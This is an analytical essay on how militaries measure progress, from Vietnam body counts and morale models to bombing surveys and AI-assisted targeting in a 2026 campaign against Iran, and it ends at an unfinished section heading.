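Leo Blanken and Jason Lepore use a principal-agent model for this problem. Economists use such models when one person depends on another whose work is hard to observe. The principal is the political leader or high command, who chooses the metric. The agent is the commander in the field, who can see the state of the war before acting. The principal can't see the state of the war, what the commander does, or how much good it does, and has only the metric to go by.

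Some commanders understand the war's purpose and work towards it whatever the metric is, but others can't see how their work serves that purpose, or have no reason to care, and simply raise the metric. The reward for raising it need not be large. It can be a medal or a better posting, which the principal can easily grant.

A metric can therefore both inform the principal and direct the commander, and it can be good for one purpose and bad for the other. In their example, the enemy is either weak or strong, and the commander attacks either directly or indirectly. The principal will end the war only if certain that the result is worth at least 10.

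| Enemy | Attack | True value | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Direct | 20 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Weak | Indirect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong | Direct | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Strong | Indirect | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under metric 1, a commander who wants a high score always picks the right attack. But the score is then always 1, so the principal can't distinguish a victory worth 20 from a struggle worth 5, and the war goes on even after it has been won. Under metric 2, the commander always picks the wrong attack, though a principal who knows this can work out from the score whether the enemy is weak or strong. Metric 3 rewards the right attack against a weak enemy and reveals the success, but against a strong enemy it gives the commander no reason to prefer either attack.

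Metric 2 also shows how optimism can arise. Suppose the principal wrongly trusts the commander to do the right thing and sees a score of 1. A trustworthy commander scores 1 only by attacking a strong enemy indirectly, so the principal believes that a hard war is going tolerably and is worth 5. In fact the enemy is weak, the true value is 0, and a direct attack would have ended the war.

In the general version, x is how informative the metric is and y is how good its incentives are. The principal believes, with probability μ, that the commander is the kind who serves the real goal. V(y) is the immediate value of what a metric-chasing commander does, and Φ is the future cost of a war that continues, which falls as either x or y improves. Blanken and Lepore assume that better information lowers this cost equally with either kind of commander. When the best metric has some of both qualities,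 their main condition can then be written as follows:

−∂Φ/∂x = (1 − μ) × (∂V/∂y − ∂Φ/∂y)

The left side is the gain from making the metric slightly more informative. The right side is the gain from slightly better incentives, which lead to better actions now and a less costly war later. At the best metric, each gain equals the cost of the improvement. The factor (1 − μ) means that incentives matter only to the extent that the principal suspects the commander of chasing the metric.

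Blanken and Lepore treat the Second World War as the case where μ is 1. The US Army grew from about 269,000 to more than 8 million, mostly with conscripts who had to serve until the war ended, so they wanted to win and go home. Their commanders also understood that the task was to destroy the enemy's forces and occupy its territory. With μ at 1, the right side of the condition is zero, and the principal can choose whichever metric is most informative for its cost. Counting destroyed enemy divisions does little harm if everyone would try to destroy them anyway.

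In Vietnam, a soldier normally went home after a year, whether or not the war was going well. Commanders couldn't easily see which actions brought the war closer to its end, and their superiors didn't know how much those commanders were working to raise the body count instead. If leaders carry over the trust that suited an earlier war, they will care too little about incentives. For example, if only one commander in five serves the real goal but leaders believe nine in ten do, they will give incentives a weight of 0.1 when it should be 0.8. Commanders will then pursue a higher body count, leaders will mistake it for progress, and the strategy will continue.

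The model helps explain how the same body count could be tolerable as information in Saigon but harmful as an order in the field. It is weaker as history, because two wars chosen to illustrate a theory don't test it, and nobody can look up the value of μ for an army. In the worked example, the commander can choose a bad action but can't falsify the score, whereas some officers in Vietnam reported more dead than they had found. When officers falsify counts, bad incentives also make the information unreliable, so leaders can't improve the two separately.

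Leaders may also use metrics for political ends. Larsen argues in *Substitute for Victory* that politicians have used such measurements to show the press and public that a war is succeeding, and that military commands have used them to keep politicians from interfering. An official who uses a metric in either way has little reason to replace a flattering number with a more accurate one.

### The case for measuring

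Some of the Vietnam data were informative. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, a later study of the hamlet files, finds that killings of civilians varied with how much control each side had over an area, as theories of civil war predict. Random grades would not produce this pattern. However, part of it may come from the grading itself, if advisers lowered a hamlet's security grade when they heard of a killing there.

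Thomas Thayer, who ran the Pentagon office that analysed the war, thought careful analysis could work even against guerrillas. In the Southeast Asia Analysis Reports, published every two months, his office combined body counts and hamlet grades with written field reports to look for trends. Mushen and Schroden credit him with honesty about the failures, which he blamed mostly on poor data and poor analysis rather than on the attempt to measure. He also recognised that the strategy of attrition had itself made enemy deaths the main test of success.

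Judgement without numbers did no better in several important cases. In 1954, French commanders were confident that the Vietnamese communists could not bring enough heavy guns through the hills around Dien Bien Phu to threaten the base. The communists brought them through, and the garrison fell. Gouré also made an error of judgement, in interpreting conversations. A set of agreed questions and a second reader might have restrained him.

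After Vietnam, the Pentagon rejected McNamara's methods and relied largely on commanders' own estimates to assess operations. According to Mushen and Schroden, the military again used numerical measures in Iraq and Afghanistan, and many of the old problems returned.

Rogers would use data only for problems where little is lost by recording something as a number. He argues that sensors can grade the wear on a vehicle's brake pads from 1 to 5, but that grading a population's anger or loyalty that way would seriously distort it. He is writing about present-day enthusiasm for data and machine learning, but his point fits the hamlet results fairly well. Advisers' grades matched other people's most closely on attacks and defences, and less closely on development. However, a crude grade for a hamlet's safety can still be useful if the same person applies it in the same way for a year, because a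 fall from B to D is a reason to go and look.

CNA suggests ways to make that kind of measure harder to corrupt. Analysts can use data that the organisation under review did not produce, collect data without warning, change the measures at random, or ask colleagues to try to cheat a measure before anyone adopts it. The 1970 version of the hamlet system moved some way in this direction, because a grade is harder to inflate when a computer calculates it from many answers. However, a headquarters that asks different questions each month can't follow a trend.

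Independent checks avoid that difficulty. The Simulmatics survey covered 106 hamlets, a little under 1 per cent of the total. If student interviewers had visited that many new hamlets each month, chosen at random, an adviser would never have known in advance which of his grades would be checked against the villagers' own account. The interviewers would still have had to stay out of the hamlets that the Viet Cong controlled.

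## Attempts to measure an enemy's morale and will to fight

In Vietnam, an interviewer could visit a friendly hamlet and check its grade against what the villagers said. A staff judging the morale of an enemy battalion can't make such a visit, and usually has only the battalion's behaviour to go by. Suppose the battalion guarding the bridge in the earlier example stops returning fire. Its soldiers may be terrified, out of ammunition, or waiting for the attackers to come closer. Their commander may also be faking low morale, for example by sending despairing radio messages to draw the brigade into an ambush.

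Even honest evidence of morale may concern the wrong people. The conscripts in the front trench, their commander and the government in the capital can differ in how long they are willing to keep fighting. RAND therefore built one model for military units and another for governments. *National Will to Fight*, by McNerney, Connable and colleagues, describes the second as an exploratory model of 15 variables. The attacker's actions also change the defenders' will to fight. A night of shelling may frighten some defenders and enrage others, so an estimate from the day before may be out of date by morning.

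Connable (2026), in *From the Editor*, the introduction to a military journal's issue on the subject, reports that early this year the US armed forces still had no official joint definition of will to fight. He thinks it "highly unlikely" that anyone will ever build a reliable model that works everywhere. He still wants staffs to make estimates, because all intelligence about an enemy is uncertain and commanders use it anyway. (He runs a research group with its own assessment tool, so he has some interest in the answer.)

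### Dupuy's multiplier

Trevor Dupuy, whose formula for combat effectiveness came up earlier, made the best-known attempt to give morale a number. His Quantified Judgment Model of 1979 used 73 variables to estimate which side would win a battle. He classed 11 of them, including morale, as intangible, meaning that nobody could yet quantify them with confidence. Morale nevertheless went into the formula for combat power. With the other factors left out, the calculation looks like this:

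Combat power = strength of troops and weapons × morale factor

In an invented example, an attacker has a strength of 1,000 and a morale factor of 1, and the defender has a strength of 1,150. If an analyst gives the defender a morale factor of 0.9, the defender's combat power is 1,035 and the defence should hold. If the factor is 0.8, the defender's combat power is 920 and the attack should succeed. Two sensible analysts who have never met the defending soldiers could easily differ by that much in their estimates of morale.

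The analyst can observe the troops, the weapons and perhaps how the unit fought last time, but the morale factor in Dupuy's model is the analyst's own judgement. Dupuy called the weighting "highly subjective" and put the word "judgment" in the model's name. The Dupuy Institute's *Human Factors in Warfare* (2016), by the military historian Shawn Woodford, notes that Dupuy published a table of suggested values but never explained in detail how to choose among them. In 1987 Dupuy wrote that morale could probably never be quantified, and Woodford thinks he never resolved the contradiction. GAO's *Models, Data, and War*, a report to the US Congress on defence analysis, warns that people can use the same quantitative methods on scientific facts and on "quantified judgment".

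In a reply to a reader, Woodford raises another weakness of a single multiplier. Dupuy had observed that poor morale probably does little harm to the performance of very good units and more harm to that of average or weak ones, but a factor of 0.8 cuts the combat power of all of them by a fifth.

Woodford suggests using behaviour to measure morale indirectly. The historian Fennell found that morale in the British Second Army in 1944 and 1945 correlated strongly with rates of sickness, battle exhaustion, desertion, absence without leave and self-inflicted wounds. Using such rates is much better than guessing, but the British army was counting its own soldiers, whereas an enemy headquarters would have to capture or intercept the figures. The figures could also be misleading, because an army that shoots deserters may have very few of them even when morale is low.

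### RAND's framework and the simulated soldier

In *Will to Fight*, Connable, McNerney and colleagues (2018) offer analysts a checklist instead of a single factor. They define will to fight as the disposition and decision to fight, act or persevere when needed. The analyst considers the unit's cohesion, leadership, competence and other characteristics, and judges how each would affect this unit in this situation. The analyst might infer what the soldiers will do under fire from reports on the unit's training, officers and earlier battles. The checklist improves on Dupuy's factor because two analysts who disagree can use it to find out where they differ, although not to settle who is right. For example, one may think the battalion's officers are hated, while the other may have read that the officers share their men's rations.

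Simulations need numbers, though, and RAND later supplied them. Its researchers had looked at 62 tabletop games and computer simulations and found that commercial designers represented human behaviour better than military ones. *Human Behavior Representation Using the RAND Will to Fight Model* (Hodges, Connable and colleagues, 2019) describes the soldiers in nearly all American military simulations as super soldiers who never feel fear. An article in War on the Rocks makes a similar criticism, that comparisons of equipment dictate official predictions of how wars will end.

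To test the effect of fear, the researchers added rules from a psychological model written in the 1990s for the commercial computer game *Close Combat*. Each simulated soldier had traits such as aggressiveness. When somebody shot at him or hit his friends, he became afraid and reacted according to his traits and experience. Across 7,840 runs, the rules always changed the results. In one series of infantry fights, at least one soldier in ten ran away. Hodges and colleagues estimated the distortion in fights between super soldiers at 10 per cent or more, and at about 60 per cent in a few cases.

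That is a good reason to worry about simulations that leave out fear, but it isn't evidence that these particular rules are correct. A rule that makes soldiers run away is bound to change who wins. To show that the new results are closer to reality, Hodges and colleagues would need data from real fights on both the soldiers' performance and the pressures on them, and they acknowledge that little such data exists.

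They were also building a newer version in which soldiers influence each other. Each soldier's disposition to fight is a number between 0 and 1, and the program updates it with this rule:

New disposition = a × (weighted average of his comrades' dispositions) + (1 − a) × his own starting disposition

The number a is how much other people sway a soldier. Suppose a determined soldier starts at 0.8 in a squad whose average is 0.4. If a is 0.5, he drops to 0.6. If a is 0.9, he drops to 0.44. If the designers had decided that a soldier flees below 0.5, he would stay in the first case and flee in the second, although the enemy did the same thing in both.

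Someone has to choose the parameter a, the starting dispositions and the weights. In RAND's version, the weights reflect analysts' assessments of how cohesive the unit is, and for an enemy unit those assessments come from the same sparse reports as before. Hodges and colleagues ask users to remember that "Soldier #3 has 14.2 will to fight" is only an analyst's proxy. The person who entered the score can remember this more easily than an officer who sees the result in a briefing two weeks later.

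### Fear in voices and a database of opinions

In *Modern Solution, Ancient Problem*, Brad DeWees (2018), a US Air Force officer trained in decision science, proposes training software to detect emotions in an adversary's text, facial expressions and tone of voice, using material that intelligence services already collect. He is most concerned with distinguishing fear from anger. Frightened people see more risk and feel less in control, which may persuade them to stop fighting, whereas angry people see less risk, feel more in control and want revenge. He adds that people tend to overestimate how much fear an enemy will feel and underestimate the anger.

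The software would infer emotion from signals such as the pitch of a voice. People would still need to use judgement to label the examples from which the program learns and to decide what a frightened enemy will do next. DeWees's best argument is that the program has no career stake in the result. An officer who planned a raid wants to hear fear in the intercepts, while a properly trained program would interpret the same speech the same way before and after the raid.

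A program that detects fear in intercepted radio messages could raise many false alarms. Suppose a staff intercepts 1,000 messages, 100 of them from frightened speakers, and the program flags 80 per cent of the frightened speakers and 20 per cent of the others. It would flag 80 messages correctly and 180 wrongly, so most of the flagged messages would come from speakers who weren't afraid.

The total number of messages the program flags as frightened may be more useful than any single flag. If the number of frightened speakers rises from 100 to 300, the number of flagged messages rises from 260 to 380, and the staff can see a change. This works only if the program's error rates stay the same, and a bombardment could easily alter them. People shout over explosions, and a program trained in quieter conditions may mistake shouting for fear. The staff also hears only the people who use radios.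 Once the enemy learns about the program, its officers can have soldiers read frightened-sounding messages from a script.

DeWees wrote before language models became common. A current model could probably sort written messages by emotion without special training, which would make that part of his proposal easier to carry out. But knowing what soldiers feel would still not be enough to predict what they will do, a problem RAND's interviewers had already encountered in Vietnam.

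In *Measuring War*, a later article in War on the Rocks, DeWees frames the difficulty differently, arguing that what matters is an action's "cognitive effect", meaning how far it changes an adversary's belief that force will serve his interests. He says plainly that AI cannot observe such effects and that people have to estimate them. Under his proposal, assessors would record in a database, after each military action, whether it had made the enemy's main decision-makers more or less likely to rely on force. The database would also describe the action and the enemy's goals, desperation and view of the world. A program could then look for patterns and predict the effect of future actions.

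However, the program would learn to predict the assessors' opinions, which would be useful only as far as they matched what the enemy thought. If the assessors credited every air strike with weakening the enemy's resolve, the program would learn that air strikes weaken resolve, and more data of the same kind would make it more confident. DeWees recognizes this danger, so he wants assessors to report to different superiors from the people who carry out the action, and he would average several independent estimates.

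Averaging assessors' estimates can cancel out errors in opposite directions, as when one assessor is too hopeful and another too gloomy. But if all of them read the same optimistic intelligence report, averaging won't remove the error they share. Assessors can also read the same evidence differently, as RAND's analysts did with interviews of prisoners and defectors in Vietnam. Averaging their readings would have produced an estimate of the Viet Cong's morale that neither side believed. A more useful check would be to ask assessors for predictions that can be scored later, such as whether the enemy will attack again within a month.

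### Kabul and Kyiv

US intelligence made two predictions about will to fight within a year, and both were badly wrong. According to Senator Angus King, officials expected the Afghan army to hold out against the Taliban for up to a year, but the South China Morning Post reported that Kabul fell within days in August 2021. King also recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine that, before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, officials explicitly told senators that Kyiv would fall in three days.

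Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who led the Defense Intelligence Agency, gave two accounts of the mistake about Ukraine. In March 2022 he said he had thought the Ukrainians were less ready than they should have been, so he had questioned their will to fight. Associated Press' *U.S. misjudged Ukraine’s will to fight Russia, officials admit* (2022) quotes him calling this "a bad assessment on my part". By May he was more defensive. In Washington Examiner's *US officials concede errors on ‘will to fight’ in Afghanistan and Ukraine*, he says that analysts had judged Ukraine's capacity to fight a Russian force of that size, and that no intelligence assessment had ever found that Ukraine lacked the will.

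Both statements could be true if Berrier had doubts that never went into a formal assessment. That would also be a problem, because a general's unwritten opinion of an ally's courage can influence a forecast without anyone being able to check it. In his March account, he also inferred poor will from poor preparation, but people who have prepared badly may still fight very hard.

The Ukrainian case is ambiguous evidence about will. Berrier also said that his analysts had overestimated the Russians and missed a "hollow force", short of trained sergeants and leaders. Ukraine might have held out partly because its soldiers were braver than expected and partly because the attack was weaker. A single forecast that Kyiv would fall depends on judgements about both sides, so its failure can't show how large each error was.

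The two forecasts were also wrong in opposite directions. The Afghan army collapsed sooner than expected, and the Ukrainians lasted far longer, so no general correction for optimism or pessimism would have fixed both forecasts. If analysts had concluded from Afghanistan that armies with American backing collapse quickly, they would have been even more wrong about Ukraine.

Much may also have depended on Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Sentinel Colorado reports that, weeks before the invasion, somebody at a private briefing asked intelligence officials whether he was another Winston Churchill or another Ashraf Ghani, the Afghan president who had fled Kabul. Officials could not have answered that question using radio intercepts from the trenches, and Zelenskyy himself may not have been able to answer it with confidence.

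Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, told senators that her agencies would review how they assess both the will and the capacity to fight, and mentioned different methodologies. KTVZ, an Oregon broadcaster, reported that the review used Ukraine and Afghanistan as cases. A review of failures alone can mislead, because a method that would have corrected both mistakes might also have made accurate forecasts wrong. The reviewers would need to test any new method on some accurate forecasts too.

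### German morale under the bombs

*The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947), by the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, found that Allied bombing in the Second World War greatly lowered German civilians' morale, but that most of them kept working. The report is far more thorough than anything a staff could hope to have during a war.

In June and July 1945, interviewers questioned 3,711 civilians in 34 towns in the American, British and French zones of occupied Germany. Some of the towns had never been bombed, while at least one had been hit with nearly 50,000 tons of bombs. The researchers used two questionnaires. The first, for people from bombed towns, contained direct questions about the raids. The second, also used in unbombed towns, covered the war in general and had nearly all its questions about bombing at the end, so that people would not guess what the interviewer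 wanted to know. The researchers compared the answers with official German morale reports, captured letters and questionnaires from foreign workers.

Bombing clearly depressed people, but answers to the general questionnaire show that the largest difference was between unbombed and lightly bombed towns, and that the effect levelled off with heavier bombing.

| Average bombs dropped on each town | Believed their leaders wanted what was best for them | Said news of raids elsewhere weakened their will to see the war through | Listened to Allied broadcasts |
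| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62% | 71% | 27% |
| About 500 tons | 52% | 79% | 38% |
| About 6,000 tons | 44% | 79% | 35% |
| About 30,000 tons | 48% | 72% | 36% |

The first 500 tons of bombs were associated with a fall of 10 percentage points in trust in the leaders. Between 6,000 and 30,000 tons, trust rose slightly. The researchers gave two likely reasons for the levelling off. Many people with the lowest morale had left the worst-hit cities, which raised the average among those who stayed. Heavy raids also seem to have made people apathetic, so that they stopped resenting their leaders and thought mainly about their own troubles.

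The comparison has weaknesses. The Allies did not choose their targets at random, so heavily bombed cities probably differed from unbombed towns in other ways. Respondents had just lost the war and were talking to its winners, which gave them a reason to say they had always distrusted the Nazis, so the researchers trusted the differences between towns more than the percentages themselves. Even these differences may understate the total effect of bombing, because people in unbombed towns had heard about the raids and expected to be next.

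Sources disagree about whether bombing makes civilians angry. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Multi-Dimensional Modeling for Irregular Warfare* cites Gavin Wilde's view that bombing typically makes people more angry than afraid and rallies them behind their government, including in Germany. The Survey found almost no such reaction there. Its researchers judged that bombing had temporarily raised morale in only 2 per cent of the 500 interviews they studied most closely, though they conceded that people questioned after the war might have forgotten a brief burst of defiance. The Initiative's article also cites Robert Pape's finding that attacks on civilians hardly ever produce the desired result, which can be true whether the people bombed are angry or exhausted.

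By the beginning of 1944, about three-quarters of Germans thought the war was lost, but it lasted another sixteen months. The Survey found that low morale had reduced industrial output only "somewhat". People in heavily bombed cities said they had missed 24 days of work in 1944, compared with 17 in unbombed towns. On a six-day week, the difference is a little over 2 per cent of the working year, and some of it must have come from damage to trams and houses rather than from low morale.

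The researchers' main explanation is that the Nazi state could punish people who stopped obeying. In 1944 the Gestapo arrested about one German adult in every 1,200 for a political or religious offence, and the number of death sentences had risen every year of the war. The researchers also point to habits of work and obedience, and to a nationalism that made defeat seem unbearable. Apathy also helped the state, since people who have stopped caring about politics are easier to control. Heavier bombing may therefore have made some Germans both more miserable and more manageable. Committed Nazis feared the bombs too, but their fear did not necessarily make them willing to give up, which is a problem for any plan that relies on detecting fear.

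If the aim of the bombing was to stop the factories, planners needed to know about output, transport and fuel, and about how far the police could keep frightened people at work. Even an accurate estimate of each target's effect on morale would not have given them this information. To lower morale the most with a given tonnage, the Survey recommended spreading lighter raids over as many places as possible. A program told to maximise the fall in morale per ton would presumably have recommended the same, and so would have sent bombers to towns that had been left alone. (The law of war now prohibits making civilians the object of an attack.)

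The Survey does not draw this conclusion. It says that the Allies could have gathered proper morale data during the war, and that using the data to guide bombing and propaganda might have made the effect on morale "appreciably greater, perhaps even crucial". Low morale did lead to behaviour that endangered the German war effort in the last months. But by then Germany was also losing territory and its economy was in chaos, and the Survey attributes the change to all of these together. Its own account of police control suggests that better morale data would have done little good much before then.

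### Whether to put morale in the planning system

Connable and colleagues argue that war games and every full estimate of a ground unit's effectiveness should include will to fight. Their strongest reason is that a computer program can't really leave it out. If nobody enters a figure for the enemy's will, the program usually treats every soldier as fighting until killed, which is also an estimate and often a poor one.

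Suppose the brigade at the bridge has two plans. It can surround the defending battalion and wait, which will cost 10 vehicles if the battalion surrenders and 60 if it fights its way out. Or it can assault at once, which will cost 30 vehicles either way. If p is the chance that the surrounded battalion surrenders, the expected loss from waiting is:

10p + 60(1 − p) = 60 − 50p

Waiting has a lower expected loss of vehicles than the assault when p, the probability that the battalion surrenders, is above 0.6. A program with no input for morale sets p to zero, calculates an expected loss of 60 vehicles from waiting, and recommends the assault. The commander may never learn that the recommendation depended on the assumption that the battalion would not surrender.

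One argument for leaving morale to the commander is that a number can look more reliable than it is. A value of 0.7 for p would appear on the screen next to the fuel figures and look just as reliable, although one captain may have guessed it from two prisoners and a radio message. Other sections would copy it into their own plans. A commander who keeps the estimate in their head can revise it whenever a patrol comes back, and everybody knows whose opinion it is. However, commanders are no better placed to know what an enemy is thinking. DeWees lists several ways in which experienced people misjudge the effects of their own actions, and Berrier misjudged will to fight despite being a lieutenant general.

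A reasonable compromise is to give the program a range for p instead of a single figure, as with the value of a day in the earlier comparison of plans A and B. If the intelligence officer thinks p lies between 0.3 and 0.8, the program can't rank the plans, because the ranking changes at 0.6. The commander then has to judge only whether p is above or below 0.6, and the staff can look for evidence that would help. It could find out, for example, whether the battalion has had any food since Tuesday, or what happened to the last soldiers from that division who tried to surrender.

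The program should treat the morale estimate as an input, one of the factors that affect how many vehicles would be lost under a plan. If the staff made low enemy morale the objective instead, the program could recommend shelling that broke the battalion's morale but did not stop the lieutenant with the firing switch.

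## The 2026 air campaign against Iran and the count of targets struck

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command (CENTCOM), the American headquarters for the Middle East, ran the US part of the campaign, called Operation Epic Fury. Its staff used AI to help choose targets. CENTCOM kept a running total of targets struck, as the headquarters in Saigon had done with enemy dead.

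The number of targets struck passed 1,000 in the first 24 hours, Defense One reported, citing the military's fact sheets and statements. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives more than 11,000 for 28 March, the 29th day, and the sheet for 6 April, the 38th day, gives more than 13,000. Going by these rounded figures, US forces struck about 360 targets a day in the four weeks after the first day, and about 220 a day from then until 6 April. The slowdown could mean that CENTCOM was running out of good targets, saving bombs or expecting the ceasefire that came later in April, but the total isn't enough to tell which.

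### What the software did and what people kept

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads CENTCOM, confirmed on 11 March that the US military was using AI in the campaign. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* quotes him as saying that the tools could turn work that took hours or days "into seconds". In the same message, which GhanaWeb's *US military confirms use of advanced AI tools in war against Iran* also covers, he said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". His spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said in a Bloomberg story reprinted by Jewish World Review that AI helped with the first screening of incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification.

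Maven, the targeting platform that US Forces Japan also used for its campaign plan, combines more than 150 kinds of data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation. Staffs used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets, but before the attack on Iran they did much of this work in minutes with Maven. Analysts, lawyers and commanders traditionally review each target. After a strike, Maven can also go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

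Preparing the list includes assessing how each target serves the operation's objectives. This assessment is partly judgement in Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, so software helped shape the final decisions that Cooper says people made.

The role of Anthropic's Claude is much less clear. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, calls it "an additional reasoning layer" inside Maven. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Maven, running Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets. Neither description makes clear whether Claude summarised reports about a site that an analyst had already chosen or ranked one site above another. CENTCOM has not said how often officers rejected the software's proposals. The Arms Control Association reports that the government has since barred Anthropic from military work for refusing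 to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited OpenAI and others to replace it.

It is also hard to say how many of the 13,000 strikes depended on AI. On 2 March, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the campaign followed "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning" against these targets, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. So people had identified many of the sites long before anyone used Maven to arrange them for the first day. Software probably mattered more for what Caine called dynamic targets, which appeared during the fighting, because a missile launcher, for example, might drive away before people could prepare a target list without it. According to LatestLY, Caine put the number of dynamic targets at more than 4,000 by 8 April, or a little over 100 a day.

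The best-known evidence that Maven saves labour predates the war. CSET reports that an Army corps used it to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. But however good the target list is, the number of targets struck also depends on loading bombs and refuelling aircraft. CENTCOM has published no estimate of how many targets its forces could have struck with the same aircraft and an older planning system.

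War on the Rocks calculates that a thousand strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. That figure assumes one person reviewed every target in sequence on the day itself, but many people could work in parallel, and planners had chosen at least some of the targets beforehand. If 50 teams had split the targets equally, each would have had 72 minutes per target. The calculation is a fair warning that a review process built for a few strikes a day will not cope with a thousand, but nobody has published how long officers actually spent on a target.

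### Cooper's claim and the evidence for it

Cooper says that the United States achieved its military objectives in less than forty days. The Washington Institute quotes him as saying that it did so by degrading Iran's ability to "project power outside its borders" and threaten the region and American interests. When the number of strikes reached 10,000 in March, he reported their results as well as the count. According to cash.ch's *US-Militär meldet massive Zerstörung iranischer Streitkräfte*, he said that Iran was launching over 90 per cent fewer missiles and drones, that it had lost 92 per cent of its largest warships, and that strikes had damaged or destroyed more than two-thirds of the factories that made its missiles, drones and warships.

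Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, credits AI with getting intelligence about threats to cockpits faster. He says this used to take twenty or thirty minutes and now takes two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 480 kilometres an hour covers at least 160 kilometres in twenty minutes, enough to carry it over a missile battery that someone on the ground already knows about. In three seconds it covers 400 metres. Goldfarb and Lindsay would give this sort of task to a machine, since the data are plentiful and everyone agrees that a crew should hear about a missile. If Conley's figures are right, the warnings are valuable whatever happened in the rest of the war.

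Cooper's figures are better evidence than a count of strikes because they describe what Iran had lost or stopped doing. But a drop in missile launches could mean either that Iran had lost its launchers or that it was saving missiles for later, much as the Viet Cong could lower their losses by hiding. Losing large warships also matters less to a force that threatens shipping with mines and drones. By autumn the main dispute was over the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry about a fifth of the world's oil.

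Strikes can do great damage there without reopening the strait, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose a tanker and its cargo are worth $200 million and the owner earns $1 million from a voyage. If the chance of losing the ship is 10 per cent, the expected loss is $20 million and the owner keeps the tanker in port. Strikes then destroy enough boats and launchers to cut the chance to 1 per cent. The expected loss is now $2 million, twice what the voyage earns, so the owner still doesn't sail. CENTCOM could truthfully report that it had cut the danger by 90 per cent, although an oil importer would have seen no change.

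### Newsweek's article and the disputed war aims

In the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports the opposing view of Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment. Feldstein told him that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. The systems don't address whether more and faster strikes bring victory. In Feldstein's view, leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were then surprised when speed and scale did not bring victory in the war.

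Feldstein criticizes the leaders, and other former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely worked as programmed. The headline's "betrayed by AI" therefore overstates what the article reports. Cooper and Feldstein could both be right if the strikes did the damage Cooper describes but did not get the United States what it wanted.

Judging the campaign requires knowing its aims. *The Pentagon classified the mission statement for Operation Epic Fury* (Nieberg and Slayton, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general won't publish the full mission statement because it is classified. Officials have publicly described the aims in different ways. The table compares four of their versions with what happened later.

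| Source of the aim | Aim | Later events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, March | Destroy weapons and infrastructure to keep Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons | In November Trump was still seeking a deal on this, and Iran insisted on keeping its enriched uranium |
| General Caine, March | Protect the United States; degrade and destroy Iran's ability to conduct and sustain combat operations | Iran and the United States exchanged strikes for nearly two weeks in July |
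| CENTCOM fact sheets, March and April | Dismantle the regime's security apparatus | The Revolutionary Guards were still reporting mined tankers in the strait in late November |
| Admiral Cooper, looking back | Degrade Iran's ability to project power and threaten the region | The July strikes reached Jordan, and an Iranian drone killed two Italians in Kuwait in November |

Cooper's objective was easy to meet, because a force's ability to threaten its neighbours is degraded whether it loses a tenth of its missiles or nine-tenths. Later attacks therefore don't prove that he was wrong. An objective to "dismantle" is much harder to meet. In *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, Turse (2026) judged the war by the objectives the president himself had stated and concluded in June that it had achieved none of them.

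The strike total does not closely measure progress toward any of the four aims, and it counts every target equally. The first day's strikes killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, whose son now leads the country. Killing him added as much to the total as hitting a storage bunker.

### The target list in July

The April ceasefire did not last. In July, after almost two weeks of strikes around the strait, Cooper recommended stopping them. O'Connor cites an Axios report that Cooper told Washington the list of targets in Iran had been "mostly exhausted". The phrase makes it sound as if CENTCOM had nothing left to bomb anywhere in Iran.

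Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026) relays the same Axios report in more detail. CENTCOM had run out of targets for the limited campaign around the strait. Another 20 per cent of the targets from Epic Fury remained, and Cooper said that attacking them was a possible next step if Trump chose to return to major combat. Otherwise, he saw no purpose in continuing the strikes. He said the two weeks of strikes had greatly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships.

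If the 13,000 strikes accounted for the other 80 per cent, about 3,250 targets remained. But the percentage covers only targets the United States had identified, so it leaves out any launcher that nobody had found. It also falls when analysts find more targets, even if the bombing is going well. Hoecherl's readiness ratio has the same weakness, since it improved when the Air Force abolished posts.

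The July episode is some evidence against the claim that commanders simply confused strikes with success. Cooper had software that could keep producing target lists, but he advised his superiors that more strikes of this kind would achieve little. Trump paused the bombing that Friday. There were also other reasons to pause, including Caine's warning about a shortage of interceptors (missiles that shoot down incoming missiles) and Oman's talks with Iran.

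Neither side had won by December. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) describes a memorandum signed in June that soon collapsed over the strait. The US Navy was blockading Iranian ports and helping tankers through the strait, while Iran was demanding that ships take a route it had chosen. Rudaw carried the Italian foreign minister's report of the deaths in Kuwait on 26 November. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported that the dispute over uranium was continuing. Israel National News reported that Trump had told a Fox News reporter he leaned towards another large campaign after the start of 2027 if there was no agreement. The Greek site Newsit reported that Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said on 4 December his country was still ready for talks, and that Pakistan offered to host them.

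### How much of the outcome belongs to AI

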